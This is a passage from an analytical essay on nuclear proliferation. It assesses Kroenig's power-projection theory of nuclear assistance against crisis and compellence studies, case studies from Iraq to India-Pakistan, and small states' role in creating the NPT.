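The Khan case also shows a limit of treating states as the only suppliers. David Albright, who wrote *Peddling Peril*, a book on the illicit trade, appeared with Kroenig at a Carnegie Endowment (2010) event. The event summary lists firms and illicit networks, as well as other states, among those who help would-be nuclear powers. Unlike states, firms don't have armies to send or freedom of action to protect.

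### Force or friendship

Kroenig's later article, *Force or Friendship?* (2014), studies opposition to nuclear programmes rather than help for them. It tests his power-projection theory against "political relationship theory", using the great powers' policies towards nuclear programmes from 1945 to 2000. Political relationship theory is the common view that a government opposes its enemies' bombs and worries less about its friends'. Kroenig reports some support for both theories, but says that power projection performed significantly better.

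The two theories make the same predictions in most cases. Both predict that a great power will oppose a hostile state within its reach and will tolerate, or even help, a friendly one beyond it. They differ on friends within reach, where the power-projection theory predicts opposition and the friendship theory predicts tolerance, and on enemies out of reach, where the predictions are reversed. American pressure on West Germany, South Korea and Taiwan, all friends within reach, is therefore strong evidence for Kroenig's power-projection theory.

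But the United States could project power against nearly every country, so this ability hardly varies within American policy. It cannot explain why the United States was hard on West Germany and easy on Britain, or why it considered bombing China in 1964 but never France. Those differences must come from friendship, how much harm the United States expected, or how easily it could pressure each country. Power projection does more to explain why the superpowers acted differently from lesser great powers such as France, which did little to oppose new nuclear states and gave them a good deal of help.

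But superpowers differ from France in other ways too. They had large alliances to hold together, and a regional nuclear war that spread would probably have reached their cities. Comparing two superpowers with a handful of weaker great powers cannot easily separate these factors. Kroenig can fairly say that they overlap with two harms on his list, entanglement and lost influence over allies. The result then supports his list as a whole better than it supports the loss of the option to invade, which gives the power-projection argument its name.

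### Too few events

A nuclear transfer matters to third countries only if it brings the recipient closer to a bomb, and *Importing the Bomb* argues that it does. Of the nine countries that acquired nuclear weapons between 1945 and 2000, three (China, Israel and Pakistan) had received sensitive help. Kroenig estimated each country's risk of acquiring the bomb in a given year, allowing for wealth, industry, rivalries and alliances, and found that sensitive help raises that risk by 711 per cent.

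This figure is imprecise. The model's coefficient for sensitive help is 2.093, with a standard error of 0.641. That implies a risk about eight times as high (*e* to the power 2.093 is about 8.1), with a conventional 95 per cent range from roughly 2 to 28 times. When Kroenig looked only at the 18 countries that were actively pursuing a bomb, the estimate fell to 4.4 times, with a range from about 1.1 to 17. Sensitive help probably matters, but there are too few successes, only nine, to estimate the size of its effect precisely.

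The result held when Kroenig changed the dates at which countries acquired the bomb, dropped other variables one at a time, and removed China, Israel and Pakistan in turn. The effect was even larger when he compared the recipients with similar countries that had received no help. But Bowen, Tariq and Weisfeiler, in *Replication data for: Nuclear Assistance Does Not Cause Nuclear Proliferation*, report that the effect disappears once the model includes fuller measures of a state's capacity, among them an index of national capability. If they are right, capable countries may both attract help and build bombs, without the help making much difference. Their challenge does not affect the separate finding about which states supply help, but it suggests that some suppliers constrained their rivals less than they hoped.

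The supplier study also relies on few events. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, which discusses related research, explains why this is a problem. Nuclear programmes are secret, so scholars disagree about which countries had one and when. With so few cases, recoding a handful can weaken a result.

Kroenig's list records only whether a state received help, not how much, so French reprocessing assistance to Egypt counts the same as French assistance to Israel. Yet the article's case studies contrast Egypt with Israel and present Egypt as having failed to find a substantial supplier. The article also describes Iraq and Taiwan as having received little help. Measuring how much help each supplier gave might produce a rather different picture, with China, Israel and Pakistan far ahead of the rest.

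The rule requiring two sources excludes any transfer that stayed secret. States under a superpower's protection had the strongest reasons to hide any help they gave, so the data could show them supplying less partly because they hid it better. The effect is probably small, since a reprocessing plant is hard to hide for decades, but a weapon design is much easier to hide.

### Civilian help

Matthew Fuhrmann asked a similar question about peaceful nuclear cooperation, which Kroenig leaves out and which is far more common. Fuhrmann used more than 2,000 bilateral agreements, signed between 1950 and 2000, to supply nuclear technology, materials or knowledge for civilian purposes. He found that suppliers used these agreements to strengthen their allies, to draw closer to the enemies of their enemies and, if they were democracies, to support other democracies.

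In his 2008 dissertation, *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy*, Fuhrmann also argued that suppliers were particularly likely to help the enemies of superpowers. Contrary to what a defender of the NPT would hope, states seeking nuclear weapons were more likely to receive civilian nuclear technology, and states that had legally renounced them were less likely to.

Fuhrmann agrees with Kroenig that strategy matters more than commerce and that a common enemy encourages help. They differ mainly on allies and superpowers. Superpowers almost never help in Kroenig's data, but they help often in Fuhrmann's, and friendship largely explains whom they choose. Two of his main cases are American cooperation with Iran from 1957 to 1979 and Soviet cooperation with Libya from 1975 to 1986. The United States gave Iran a research reactor and weapons-grade uranium to run it, but not enrichment or reprocessing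 plants, which would count as sensitive. In 2005 it agreed to sell reactor parts and fuel to India, which had the bomb and had never joined the treaty. Fuhrmann thinks Washington wanted a counterweight to China, much as Rusk had suggested in 1964.

These findings are a problem for Kroenig only if civilian nuclear help makes proliferation more likely. *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann's companion article, reports that countries receiving such help are more likely to start weapons programmes and to build the bomb, especially when they face security threats. If so, the superpowers were raising the risk of proliferation in countries they could invade. Fuhrmann argues that suppliers do this unknowingly, which is plausible for the 1950s but much less so after India's 1974 test showed that a civilian programme could lead to a bomb. An explanation more favourable to Kroenig is that the added risk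 was small enough for a superpower to accept in exchange for an ally's goodwill. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* gives this view some support, since it disputes the link between civilian programmes and the bomb.

Fuhrmann also studied ten agreements that his model failed to predict. Three of them, Italy's with Iraq, West Germany's with Brazil and China's with Algeria, involve pairs that appear in Kroenig's table. The exceptions led him to test whether new suppliers might behave differently from established ones and whether countries with oil might attract more help, but he found no significant support for either idea. This leaves no strong commercial alternative to the strategic accounts, but the Italian and West German cases also go against Kroenig's claim about dependence on a superpower. Perhaps those two governments did not expect Washington to punish them much.

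### From suppliers to victims

The abstract of Kroenig's *The Nuclear Revolution, Relative Gains, and International Nuclear Assistance* says the research shows that the costs of proliferation are "most heavily borne" by the most powerful states. The supplier data alone are not enough to establish this broader conclusion.

Every possible supplier in the study had nuclear weapons or had mastered part of the fuel cycle, so the weak states are countries such as France, China and Pakistan, which are weak only compared with a superpower. Kuwait had nothing to supply, so it could not have refused a request. The data can therefore show that the United States had more to lose from an Israeli bomb than France did, but not that it had more to lose than Jordan.

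Suppliers also choose whom their help will harm. France helped Israel because it expected the harm to fall on Egypt. The case fits Kroenig's theory, which counts Egypt as powerful relative to Israel because it could send an army across the border. But Egypt was a poor country that needed foreign help for its own nuclear ambitions, so this "relatively powerful" state was far from the great powers said to gain most from nonproliferation. The supply data also omit the harm to Egypt, since they record only France's decision.

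Part of this objection has a good answer. Helping another country build a bomb is expensive and hard to undo, so a government has every reason to consider its own safety carefully before doing it. Such decisions are therefore better evidence of what governments fear than speeches at treaty conferences. If suppliers consistently avoided arming countries they might one day want to fight, they believed small arsenals restrain strong states and acted on that belief. That supports the first step of the power-projection argument, even for a reader who rejects Kroenig's ranking of the victims.

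A better test would follow one country as its power grew. In a passage that Good Authority quotes, Kroenig wrote that China was probably becoming more worried about distant nuclear programmes as it modernised its forces and began to think about using them far from home. He suggested that this might partly explain why its sensitive exports had declined. The timing is roughly right, but China also joined the NPT in 1992 and wanted better trade and relations with the United States, and either could have caused the decline.

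## Wars and crises: whether a small arsenal keeps stronger states out

The governments in Kroenig's supplier data acted as though a few bombs could hold off a stronger army. If they were wrong, a great power loses little when a weak state gets nuclear weapons, and the power-projection argument fails. Political scientists have looked for this deterrent effect in records of hundreds of crises and threats, and several recent wars allow closer comparisons. The evidence suggests that nuclear weapons discourage a stronger state from conquering their owner or overthrowing its government but do much less to stop air strikes.

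### Who prevails in a crisis

Beardsley and Asal (2009), in *Winning with the Bomb*, used the International Crisis Behavior data set to study who prevailed in crises from 1945 to 2000 and how long the crises lasted. They looked at each crisis from both opponents' sides and counted a state as prevailing if it won concessions or if its opponent dropped its own demands.

In crises, nuclear states were more likely to prevail over opponents without the bomb, and those crises were much shorter than crises between two non-nuclear states. Nuclear states did less well against each other. This fits Kroenig's claim that a new arsenal weakens strong states' threats, since a nuclear power should expect to get its way less often against a newly armed opponent.

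However, the comparison is between different countries. Many of the nuclear-armed opponents in those years were large states such as the Soviet Union and China, which would have been hard to coerce even without nuclear weapons. The power-projection argument is mostly about states keeping what they have, but the measure counts that the same as taking something from an opponent.

Beardsley and Asal addressed that question more directly in *Nuclear weapons as shields* (2009). After correcting for two possible biases in their sample of crises, they found that opponents of nuclear states showed restraint in using violence. Nuclear weapons had little effect on how often crises occurred. States still developing a bomb were more prone to crises, perhaps because their programmes alarmed other states or because states that already have enemies are more likely to start programmes.

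### Threats that worked and threats that failed

Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann argued in 2013 that crisis records were the wrong evidence to use. They expanded their analysis in *Standoffs*, a chapter of a 2017 book. They point out that about 85 per cent of the cases in the International Crisis Behavior data contain no coercive threat, and that many concern trespassing fishing boats or minor border clashes. Studies that use such data often treat the 1991 Gulf War as an American success, although Iraq rejected the ultimatum to leave Kuwait and the coalition had to fight.

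Sechser and Fuhrmann used a list, compiled by Sechser, of 210 threats between 1918 and 2001. In each, a state demanded a change to the status quo and threatened force if the target refused. Several states joined in some of the threats, so the list yields 242 pairs of challenger and target. The challenger had the bomb in 49 of them. A threat counted as a success only if the target met every demand and the challenger did not have to use force. Sechser and Fuhrmann then estimated how much the bomb changed the chance of success, allowing for the stakes, the balance of conventional forces, past conflict between the two states and any show of force.

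| Measure | Challenger with the bomb | Challenger without it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of threats that succeeded | 20% | 32% |
| Estimated chance of success, other factors equal | 29% | 41% |
| Same estimate, against targets without the bomb | 24% | 40% |
| Share of challengers that made a show of force | 78% | 74% |

The 12-point gap in the second row is not statistically significant, so Sechser and Fuhrmann claim only that the bomb gives threats no detectable help, not that it makes them less effective. The result held when they counted warheads or compared the two sides' arsenals. It also held when they relaxed the definition of success, for instance by still counting a success when the challenger used limited force and the target suffered fewer than 100 deaths.

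Sechser and Fuhrmann argue that coercion usually involves taking something, such as a province or a group of hostages, and that nuclear weapons are poorly suited to that. Using one would do a state far more harm than the stake was worth, so the target does not believe the threat. China could not make Vietnam leave Cambodia in 1979, and the American arsenal did not free the hostages in Tehran. But they make an exception for self-defence, where a government may be fighting for its survival and a nuclear threat is much easier to believe.

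With that exception, Sechser and Fuhrmann's scepticism about coercion is compatible with Kroenig's argument and may even help it. A new nuclear state that cannot bully its neighbours does them less harm, while its ability to deter an invader still takes an option away from the great powers. South Africa, which had a small arsenal in the 1980s, demanded that Mozambique, Lesotho, Botswana, Zimbabwe and Zambia stop supporting the African National Congress, and Sechser and Fuhrmann count all of these threats as failures. The example is weaker than it looks, because South Africa kept its bombs secret and could hardly frighten anyone with them.

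### The threats nobody makes

Kroenig, Hans Noel and Miriam Krieger reanalyzed the same list in *Why nuclear superiority matters for compellence* (2014) and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They agreed that, since 1945, nuclear states had succeeded in 10 of 49 attempts and non-nuclear states in 16 of 69, which is no real difference. But they argued that Sechser and Fuhrmann had overlooked how often states try. Nuclear states made a threat about once in every 1,000 opportunities, compared with about once in every 16,000 for non-nuclear states. As a result, nuclear states succeeded about once in every 5,000 opportunities and non-nuclear states about once in every 69,000.

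Those ratios probably reflect the traits of great powers more than the effects of nuclear weapons. An opportunity is presumably one state facing another in one year, and most pairs of non-nuclear states, such as Paraguay and Luxembourg, have nothing to quarrel about. The United States made 17 of the 49 nuclear threats. It had fleets and allies all over the world and would have had many disputes even without nuclear weapons.

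Kroenig and his colleagues reply that the same countries behave differently depending on which side has more warheads. Nuclear-armed states threatened weaker opponents 49 times and never threatened one with a larger arsenal. That count depends on how the list treats doubtful cases. It evidently leaves out Nikita Khrushchev's ultimatums to the Western powers over Berlin in 1958 and 1961, when the Soviet arsenal was much smaller than theirs.

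Their conclusion also creates a difficulty for Kroenig's own theory. If nuclear superiority gives a state the upper hand, then an arsenal of ten warheads should do little to restrain the United States, which has thousands. The two claims can be reconciled if superiority helps a great power win a dispute, but even a small risk of losing a city still keeps it from invading. In that case, the loss of bargaining power on Kroenig's list must be smaller than he suggests.

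Seven of the 49 threats were against states that already had nuclear weapons, the cases most relevant to a small arsenal. Sechser and Fuhrmann list four of the seven as failures: Soviet threats against China, two in 1969 and one in 1979, and India's threat against Pakistan in 2001. In all four, a larger power made demands of a neighbour with a smaller or newer arsenal and did not get what it wanted, at least at first. China agreed to talks over the disputed border in 1969, but only after some fighting. Four cases prove little, but they fit Kroenig's theory, which is about this kind of case.

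### Why the studies disagree

The nuclear states in all of these studies built the bomb for a reason. Some had been in wars and expected more, while others were great powers with interests in many regions. A raw comparison between nuclear and non-nuclear states therefore mixes the effect of the bomb with the effects of whatever led a country to build it. Controlling for wealth or military strength helps, but nobody can measure how badly a government wanted to fight.

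Crises and threats are also a biased sample, because states choose whether to enter them. Suppose a great power has ten quarrels with a small nuclear state. It drops eight because the danger is plain, and attacks in the other two because it thinks it can win easily. A data set of crises will contain only those two, so the bomb will seem not to have deterred the great power at all.

*Escalation Management in the Early Stages of International Crisis* (Beardsley, Wilkenfeld and colleagues, 2024) describes the problem in terms of two kinds of deterrence. General deterrence keeps a challenger from starting a crisis, and immediate deterrence makes it back down once a crisis has begun. A challenger that starts a crisis has already taken its opponent's known strength into account and decided to go ahead, so the opponent's strength may seem to matter less than it does. The power-projection argument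 is mainly about general deterrence, which leaves no crisis to record when it works.

Sechser and Fuhrmann checked whether nuclear states chose harder disputes and found the reverse. Only 51 per cent of nuclear states' demands concerned territory or leadership, compared with 72 per cent for other states. They also used a model that jointly estimates whether a state makes a threat and whether the threat works, and they report that their conclusion holds. But these checks cannot detect demands that a stronger state never made because its target had the bomb.

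Success rates can also be a poor measure of leverage, because a state that gains leverage may ask for more and be refused about as often as before. Suppose a state without the bomb demands one island and gets it a third of the time. If it demands three islands once it has the bomb, and still succeeds a third of the time, its success rate is the same but it gets three times as much. Sechser and Fuhrmann had used similar reasoning to explain why conventional strength did not predict success in their data. A post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva objected that they had not seen what this reasoning implied for their finding about nuclear weapons.

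Downes and Glaser (2024) argue in *Compelling with the Bomb* that both sides of the debate have drawn unwarranted conclusions by neglecting selection. A later version of their paper, *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*, separates crises that a target could have avoided from threats that take it by surprise. When both states could have avoided a crisis but did not, they are evenly matched in strength and commitment, so their arsenals don't predict the result. If Downes and Glaser are right, a success rate of 20 or 30 per cent is very weak evidence of how much the bomb is worth.

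### Wars between pairs of states

Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller studied conflict itself instead of threats. An earlier article had reported that two nuclear-armed states were about 2.7 million times less likely to fight a war than other pairs of states. Bell and Miller reran its analysis and traced that number to a computational error (Bell and Miller 2013). Using better methods, they found in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict* (2015) that two nuclear states were not significantly less likely to fight a war.

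Bell and Miller offer ordinary reasons why nuclear states seldom fight each other. Most are far apart, and war between great powers is very costly even without nuclear weapons. After accounting for how often two states had fought before they had the bomb, Bell and Miller found little support for the popular idea that nuclear rivals fight more small conflicts because they dare not fight large ones.

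Pairs in which only one state had the bomb were more prone to low-level conflict, though not to war. Bell and Miller think this happens because a nuclear state widens its interests and gets into disputes with countries it had not fought before. They found no evidence that such states regularly used the bomb as a shield for attacking stronger opponents. In 2013 they inferred that a nuclear Iran would be more likely to quarrel with new adversaries in the Gulf than to fight more with Israel, the United States, Iraq or Saudi Arabia. That would be bad for some small states, and it partly offsets any reassurance they might take from Sechser and Fuhrmann's work.

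Bell and Miller's finding that two nuclear states are not significantly less likely to fight a war matters most for the power-projection argument, because the great powers most able to invade a new nuclear state have the bomb themselves. But the evidence for it is weak. Nine nuclear states make only 36 pairs, and most of those pairs, such as Britain and Israel or France and India, have no reason to fight. With so few possible wars, the data could fit a large deterrent effect as well as none. A later reanalysis that handled differences between pairs in another way found the emboldening effect less robust than Bell and Miller had claimed, and a deterrent effect more robust. Bell and Miller also allowed that nuclear weapons may still deter wars of conquest.

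Counting only direct wars can mislead too. Atwell and Logan (2026), in *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, add a measure of indirect conflict and find that pairs of nuclear states are significantly more likely to fight indirectly. If a great power that dares not invade can still arm its opponent's enemies, that partly makes up for the freedom of action it has lost.

### Iraq and North Korea

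The statistics neither show nor rule out that a small arsenal deters invasion, so individual cases matter more. The best-known comparison is between Iraq and North Korea. In March 2003 the United States invaded Iraq, partly on the claim that Saddam Hussein was rebuilding his nuclear programme. It took Baghdad in three weeks, and searchers later found that he had no such programme. When North Korea expelled international inspectors that same winter, announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and began extracting plutonium for bombs from spent reactor fuel, the United States responded with talks.

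Nuclear weapons may not be what kept the United States from invading North Korea. In 2003 American intelligence thought North Korea might have one or two, but nobody knew whether it could deliver them, and it did not test one until October 2006. It could certainly shell Seoul, which lies about 50 kilometres from the border, within range of its artillery. It also had a large army and a defence treaty with China, which had fought the United States on its behalf in 1950.

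Iraq had none of this protection. The coalition had wrecked much of its army in 1991, sanctions had kept it from recovering, and American and British aircraft patrolled large parts of its airspace. It had no ally willing to fight for it, and Kuwait let the invading army assemble on its territory. These differences between Iraq and North Korea would have led to the same result without any nuclear weapons.

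North Korea's earlier history supports the same conclusion. In 1968 it seized an American naval ship, the USS *Pueblo*, and held the crew for eleven months. Sechser and Fuhrmann list the American threat to get the ship back as a failure. In 1994 the Clinton administration considered bombing the reactor at Yongbyon, but American commanders expected a war to cause hundreds of thousands of military casualties, and Washington settled for a deal. The United States has not attacked North Korea since the 1953 armistice ended the fighting in the Korean War, either before or after the North's first nuclear test, so the record shows no separate effect of the bomb.

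By Kroenig's argument, then, an American president lost little when North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. Invasion was already so unattractive that, in the terms of the earlier numerical example, the option was worth close to zero. The arsenal may matter more now because it can probably reach the continental United States, which artillery never could, and it would still protect the government in Pyongyang if South Korea found a way to neutralize the artillery.

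### Libya

Libya is a clearer example of what a great power might lose. In December 2003 Muammar Gaddafi agreed to give up his nuclear programme, and American aircraft carried away equipment and a bomb design supplied by the Khan network. In March 2011, during an uprising against him, France, Britain and the United States began bombing his forces under a Security Council resolution to protect civilians. Rebels overthrew him with the help of the bombing and killed him in October.

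If Gaddafi had kept his nuclear programme, he might still not have had a bomb by 2011. Much of the equipment was still in crates when he gave the programme up, and Libya had little of the industry needed to use it. Even if he had built a few weapons, he could hardly have used them against the uprising without destroying the cities he was trying to keep. The warheads might even have given outsiders a new reason to intervene in the civil war, to secure them.

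Even so, a Libyan bomb would probably have kept the intervening governments out. They had so little at stake in Libya that even a very small risk to one of their cities would have outweighed it. Gaddafi was also about to lose everything, which would have made a threat against Naples or Marseille easier to believe than most nuclear threats. If the coalition had not intervened, the people of Benghazi, whom Gaddafi's troops were approaching when the bombing began, would have lost the most.

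The war also shows that a state can overthrow a government without sending an army. Western aircraft and Libyan fighters together overthrew Libya's government. A nuclear state that can deter an invasion but not an air campaign could therefore still lose its government if it faced a serious rebellion.

### Iran

Iran's case is a test of whether being close to a bomb, rather than having one, keeps stronger states out. By June 2025 it held 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, a short technical step from the 90 per cent that weapons need. Rafael Grossi, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, warned that the material could have made up to ten bombs, but said this did not mean Iran had a weapon, according to Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile of near-weapons grade*. Israel attacked on 13 June, the United States joined in, and in twelve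 days they destroyed or badly damaged Iran's known enrichment plants.

Iran then barred inspectors from the bombed sites. In September 2025 it agreed to let them into undamaged sites, but stopped carrying out the agreement when the United Nations restored sanctions later that month. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran again and hit more nuclear facilities. The heaviest fighting wound down in April, but the two sides have not reached a deal. On 12 November President Trump suggested there was no need for one, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*.

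The agency's board referred Iran to the Security Council in September 2026, the first such referral in twenty years. Its inspectors visited the Bushehr power plant that month but have not seen the other key sites. In a confidential report of 13 November, the agency said it could not rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material from peaceful use. It did not know where the 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium were. It was also increasingly worried about an enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran declared the plant in 2025, and inspectors had been due to visit it on the day the bombing began. *IAEA besorgt über iranische Urananreicherungsanlage in Isfahan* (Murphy and Götz, 2026) reports that diplomats believe the plant is in a tunnel complex, where Grossi suspects much of the uranium is also stored.

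Iran told the UN nuclear agency that talks on restarting inspections could not resume while the American president was openly threatening its nuclear sites, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*. Before the June 2025 strikes, inspectors had been at Iranian facilities almost daily. The strikes set back Iran's ability to enrich uranium, but they left the attackers knowing less about the uranium it had already enriched.

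Iran's stockpile did not protect it and was the main reason for attacking it. That fits Beardsley and Asal's finding that states with weapons programmes have more crises, and it shows how dangerous the period just before a state gets a weapon can be. It does not show that a finished bomb would have prevented the strikes. The attackers clearly preferred to act before Iran had one, but they may have feared either that a bomb would protect Iran from them or that Iran would use it.

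The timing of other strikes on nuclear programmes suggests that at least the first reason matters. Israel bombed the Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, before either country had a weapon. No government has bombed another country's stock of finished warheads. The United States considered attacking the Chinese programme, and Soviet officials hinted at doing so in 1969, but neither attacked after China had tested a weapon. Once a state has even a few warheads, its opponents will therefore probably not try to disarm it by force unless they think they can find every one.

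### India and Pakistan

India and Pakistan best show that nuclear weapons do not prevent all fighting. In 1971, before either had tested a weapon, the Indian army invaded East Pakistan and helped it become Bangladesh. Both countries tested weapons in 1998. The next year, Pakistani soldiers seized heights on the Indian side of the line that divides Kashmir. India drove them off with heavy casualties but kept its own troops and aircraft on its side of the line. After gunmen attacked the Indian parliament in December 2001, India massed its army on the border for months but did not invade.

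Since then India has been willing to go further with air strikes. In February 2019, after a suicide bomber killed 40 Indian paramilitary police in Kashmir, Indian aircraft bombed a site near Balakot, India's first air strike on Pakistani territory outside Kashmir since 1971. Pakistan struck back the next day, shot down an Indian aircraft and soon returned its pilot. In May 2025, after gunmen killed 26 people at a tourist spot in Kashmir, India fired missiles at nine sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-held Kashmir. Four days of fighting with missiles, drones and aircraft followed, and Indian strikes hit several Pakistani air bases before a ceasefire on 10 May.

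Pakistan has about 170 warheads, far more than a small arsenal in the sense used here, and it threatens to use them early in a conflict. Bell and Miller cite the political scientist Vipin Narang's argument that nuclear weapons deter conventional attack only if a state arranges its forces for that purpose, as they say Pakistan does. If a force this large, arranged to deter conventional attack, cannot stop air strikes, a country with ten warheads and no settled doctrine is unlikely to stop them either.

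*Conventional options theory* is one explanation of how India has used force against nuclear-armed Pakistan. *Threading the Needle* (2025), an article on conventional coercion in nuclear crises, argues that a nuclear state can coerce a nuclear rival if it has an effective way to make limited gains with conventional forces and a strong second-strike capability, meaning nuclear forces that can survive an attack and retaliate. The target then backs down because any escalation would do it too much harm. But the attacker has to stay below the level that would provoke a nuclear response, which makes military success harder. India's success has been limited. It said that its aircraft had hit the Balakot site in 2019, but independent analysts who studied satellite images found the buildings there still standing, and attacks in Kashmir continued.

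India might not have invaded Pakistan even if neither country had nuclear weapons. Pakistan has a large army, and in 1971 India was attacking a distant province whose population had already risen against the government. Still, India had strong reasons to do more than it did in 1999 and 2001, and it held back in ways that are hard to explain without nuclear weapons. In 1999, for example, it kept its aircraft on its own side of the Line of Control, even though this meant more Indian deaths and a longer fight.

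Other wars suggest that nuclear weapons deter attacks that threaten a state's existence, but not more limited ones. Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in 1973, although they had good reason to suspect it had the bomb, mainly to retake territory it had occupied six years earlier. Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from Britain in 1982. In August 2024, Ukraine sent troops into the Kursk province of Russia, which has the world's largest nuclear arsenal, and held part of the province for months. None of these attackers was trying to overthrow the nuclear state's government or conquer its heartland.

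### How strong an effect the argument needs

Judging by the cases, a nuclear arsenal probably protects its owner well against conquest and the forcible overthrow of its government, but not against limited strikes, incursions or proxy war. India's strikes on Pakistan show that nuclear weapons don't deter every attack by a stronger state. Even the protection against conquest and overthrow is not certain, because so few stronger states have both wanted to conquer a nuclear state and been able to.

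The first of Kroenig's costs, the loss of the option to invade, requires only that a small arsenal stop invasion and conquest. This narrow effect also suits Kroenig's definition of power better than full immunity would. If an arsenal stopped every kind of attack, Israel would lose as much from an Iranian bomb as many states with larger armies, because it could no longer use its air force against Iran. If an arsenal stops only invasion and conquest, a state that can bomb but not invade keeps most of its options, and the main losers are the states that can land an army. Israel would still lose the option to destroy Iran's nuclear programme from the air.

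The other harms Kroenig lists depend on deterrence to different degrees. If the effect is narrow, a great power's threats lose only part of their force, because it can still threaten to bomb. The United States and its allies bombed Serbia in 1999 without invading it, and Serbia gave way. Influence over allies also weakens only partly, since an ally with its own bomb might still want help against raids and air attack. Entanglement can happen even if the arsenal deters no one. A great power will also spend money and effort on stopping a programme as long as it believes the bomb would matter, even if mistaken.

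Gavin's point about North Korea's influence on American policy can be true even if a small arsenal only deters invasion. Stronger versions of the argument go too far, because a small arsenal does not end a great power's freedom of action toward the country that has it. The United States has overthrown governments by invasion in Grenada, Panama, Afghanistan and Iraq, none of which had the bomb, and it has not invaded a country of Iraq's size since 2003. It has used air power far more often. A new arsenal takes away the option of invasion, which American presidents seldom choose, though the possibility of invasion may strengthen their other threats.

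In the earlier numerical example, invading was worth 8 to the great power before its target had nuclear weapons and −2 afterwards. Suppose the great power could also bomb the target from the air, which would be worth 6 without the risk of nuclear retaliation. If bombing carries a 1 per cent chance of retaliation that would do 200 in damage, the expected loss is 2, and bombing is still worth 4. The great power will bomb instead of invading, so the arsenal reduces its gain from 8 to 4, rather than to 0.

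Under the narrow effect, the great power can switch to a weaker form of intervention, such as air strikes. The small neighbour still loses the full 50, because it needs foreign troops to free it from an occupying army. The narrow effect therefore makes Kroenig right about which powerful states lose the most, but it reduces the size of their loss while the neighbour's stays the same.

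## What small states did: proposals, treaties and surveys

A small state started the campaign for a nonproliferation treaty. Neither the simple claim that nonproliferation mainly serves the great powers nor Kroenig's own argument would lead anyone to expect this. The simple claim implies that small states would resist nonproliferation. Kroenig's argument implies that only states that want a bomb to keep a stronger country out would resist, and that weak states far from any likely new nuclear power would not much care.

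### Ireland and Latin America

In October 1958 Frank Aiken, Ireland's foreign minister, asked the UN General Assembly to consider how to stop more countries from getting nuclear weapons. He withdrew his draft resolution after a test vote in which more delegations abstained than supported it, then introduced a new version each year. The Soviet bloc abstained in 1959, and the United States and several of its allies abstained in 1960. In December 1961 the Assembly unanimously adopted an Irish resolution. It called on nuclear states not to hand over control of their weapons or the information needed to make them, and on other states not to make or acquire any. Articles I and II of the NPT divide the duties in much the same way.

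Ireland was neutral and had a very small army, so by Kroenig's test it had no freedom of action to lose if another state got nuclear weapons. It also had no plans to build a bomb. Aiken argued that nuclear war would become more likely as more governments became able to start one, and a neutral country next to Britain could hardly count on escaping it. He wanted general disarmament but was unwilling to wait for it, so the Irish text left existing arsenals alone. A small state thus proposed the unequal arrangement that critics later blamed on the great powers, while Washington was still planning to share nuclear weapons with its allies.

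Latin American governments sought more than a ban on acquiring nuclear weapons. After Soviet missiles in Cuba brought the region close to nuclear war in 1962, the presidents of Bolivia, Brazil, Chile, Ecuador and Mexico called in 1963 for a nuclear-free zone. The Mexican diplomat Alfonso García Robles led the negotiations for the Treaty of Tlatelolco, which opened for signature in February 1967, more than a year before the NPT. Its members may not make or acquire nuclear weapons or let anyone else keep them on their territory. All five recognised nuclear states have ratified a separate protocol in which they promise not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against members.

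The Latin American treaty kept the great powers' weapons out of the region and obtained a promise that the NPT does not contain, so it is hard to see it as a service to them. Washington did benefit, because the treaty made a second Cuban missile crisis less likely, but the members wanted that at least as much. The treaty's weakness was that Argentina and Brazil, the countries in the region best able to build a bomb, did not bring it fully into force for themselves until 1994, after they had settled their rivalry.

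### Joining and extending the treaty

In June 1968 the General Assembly commended the draft NPT by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions. The four opponents were Albania, Cuba, Tanzania and Zambia, all small states. India, Brazil, Argentina and France were among those abstaining. About sixty countries signed on the first day, and membership reached about 90 by 1975 and more than 170 by 1995.

The countries that could have built a bomb generally joined the treaty late. West Germany and Italy ratified in 1975, Japan in 1976 and Switzerland in 1977. South Africa joined in 1991, after dismantling its small arsenal, Argentina in 1995 and Brazil in 1998. Most of the early members had nothing to give up. *Durable institution under fire?* counts just over 30 states that have ever explored the nuclear option, including the nine that now have the bomb. At least 150 of the treaty's 186 non-nuclear members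 therefore renounced weapons they had never tried to get. Their signatures show that they saw no great harm in the treaty, not that they gained from it. The late joiners are better evidence of whether states gained, because they could have built a bomb instead.

The treaty's members had one good chance to change its terms, in 1995, when its original 25 years ended and a majority had to decide whether to extend it indefinitely or for a fixed time. The Cold War was over, so the nuclear powers could no longer cite it as a reason not to disarm. According to *The Nonproliferation Complex*, non-nuclear states could have threatened to abandon the treaty unless disarmament began, renewed it for a limited period or let it lapse. Instead, the conference extended it indefinitely without a vote.

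The essay stresses the influence of veteran specialists, who warned of chaos if the treaty expired and whose institutions would have lost their purpose and funding. This interest may explain their advice, but governments made the decision, and a government that thought the treaty was a trick to keep it weak had little reason to listen to a think tank. Many delegations probably feared that a limited extension would give their neighbours an expiry date to prepare for. The non-nuclear states did receive a statement of principles on disarmament, a stronger review process and a resolution on the Middle East, but none of these legally bound the nuclear powers.

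### Complaints about unequal duties

India never signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. According to *The Nonproliferation Complex*, it complained throughout the Cold War that the treaty would keep countries like itself permanently subordinate to the nuclear powers. India had a particular reason to object to this inequality, because China, one of the five states the treaty recognised as nuclear powers, had defeated it in a border war in 1962. Ireland had no such neighbour and could accept the unequal terms more easily.

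Many members made the same complaint, though they did not face the same danger. Some sent no delegates to the early review conferences, which take place every five years, and those who came denounced the nuclear states for duplicity. The 1980 conference ended without a final declaration because members disagreed about disarmament.

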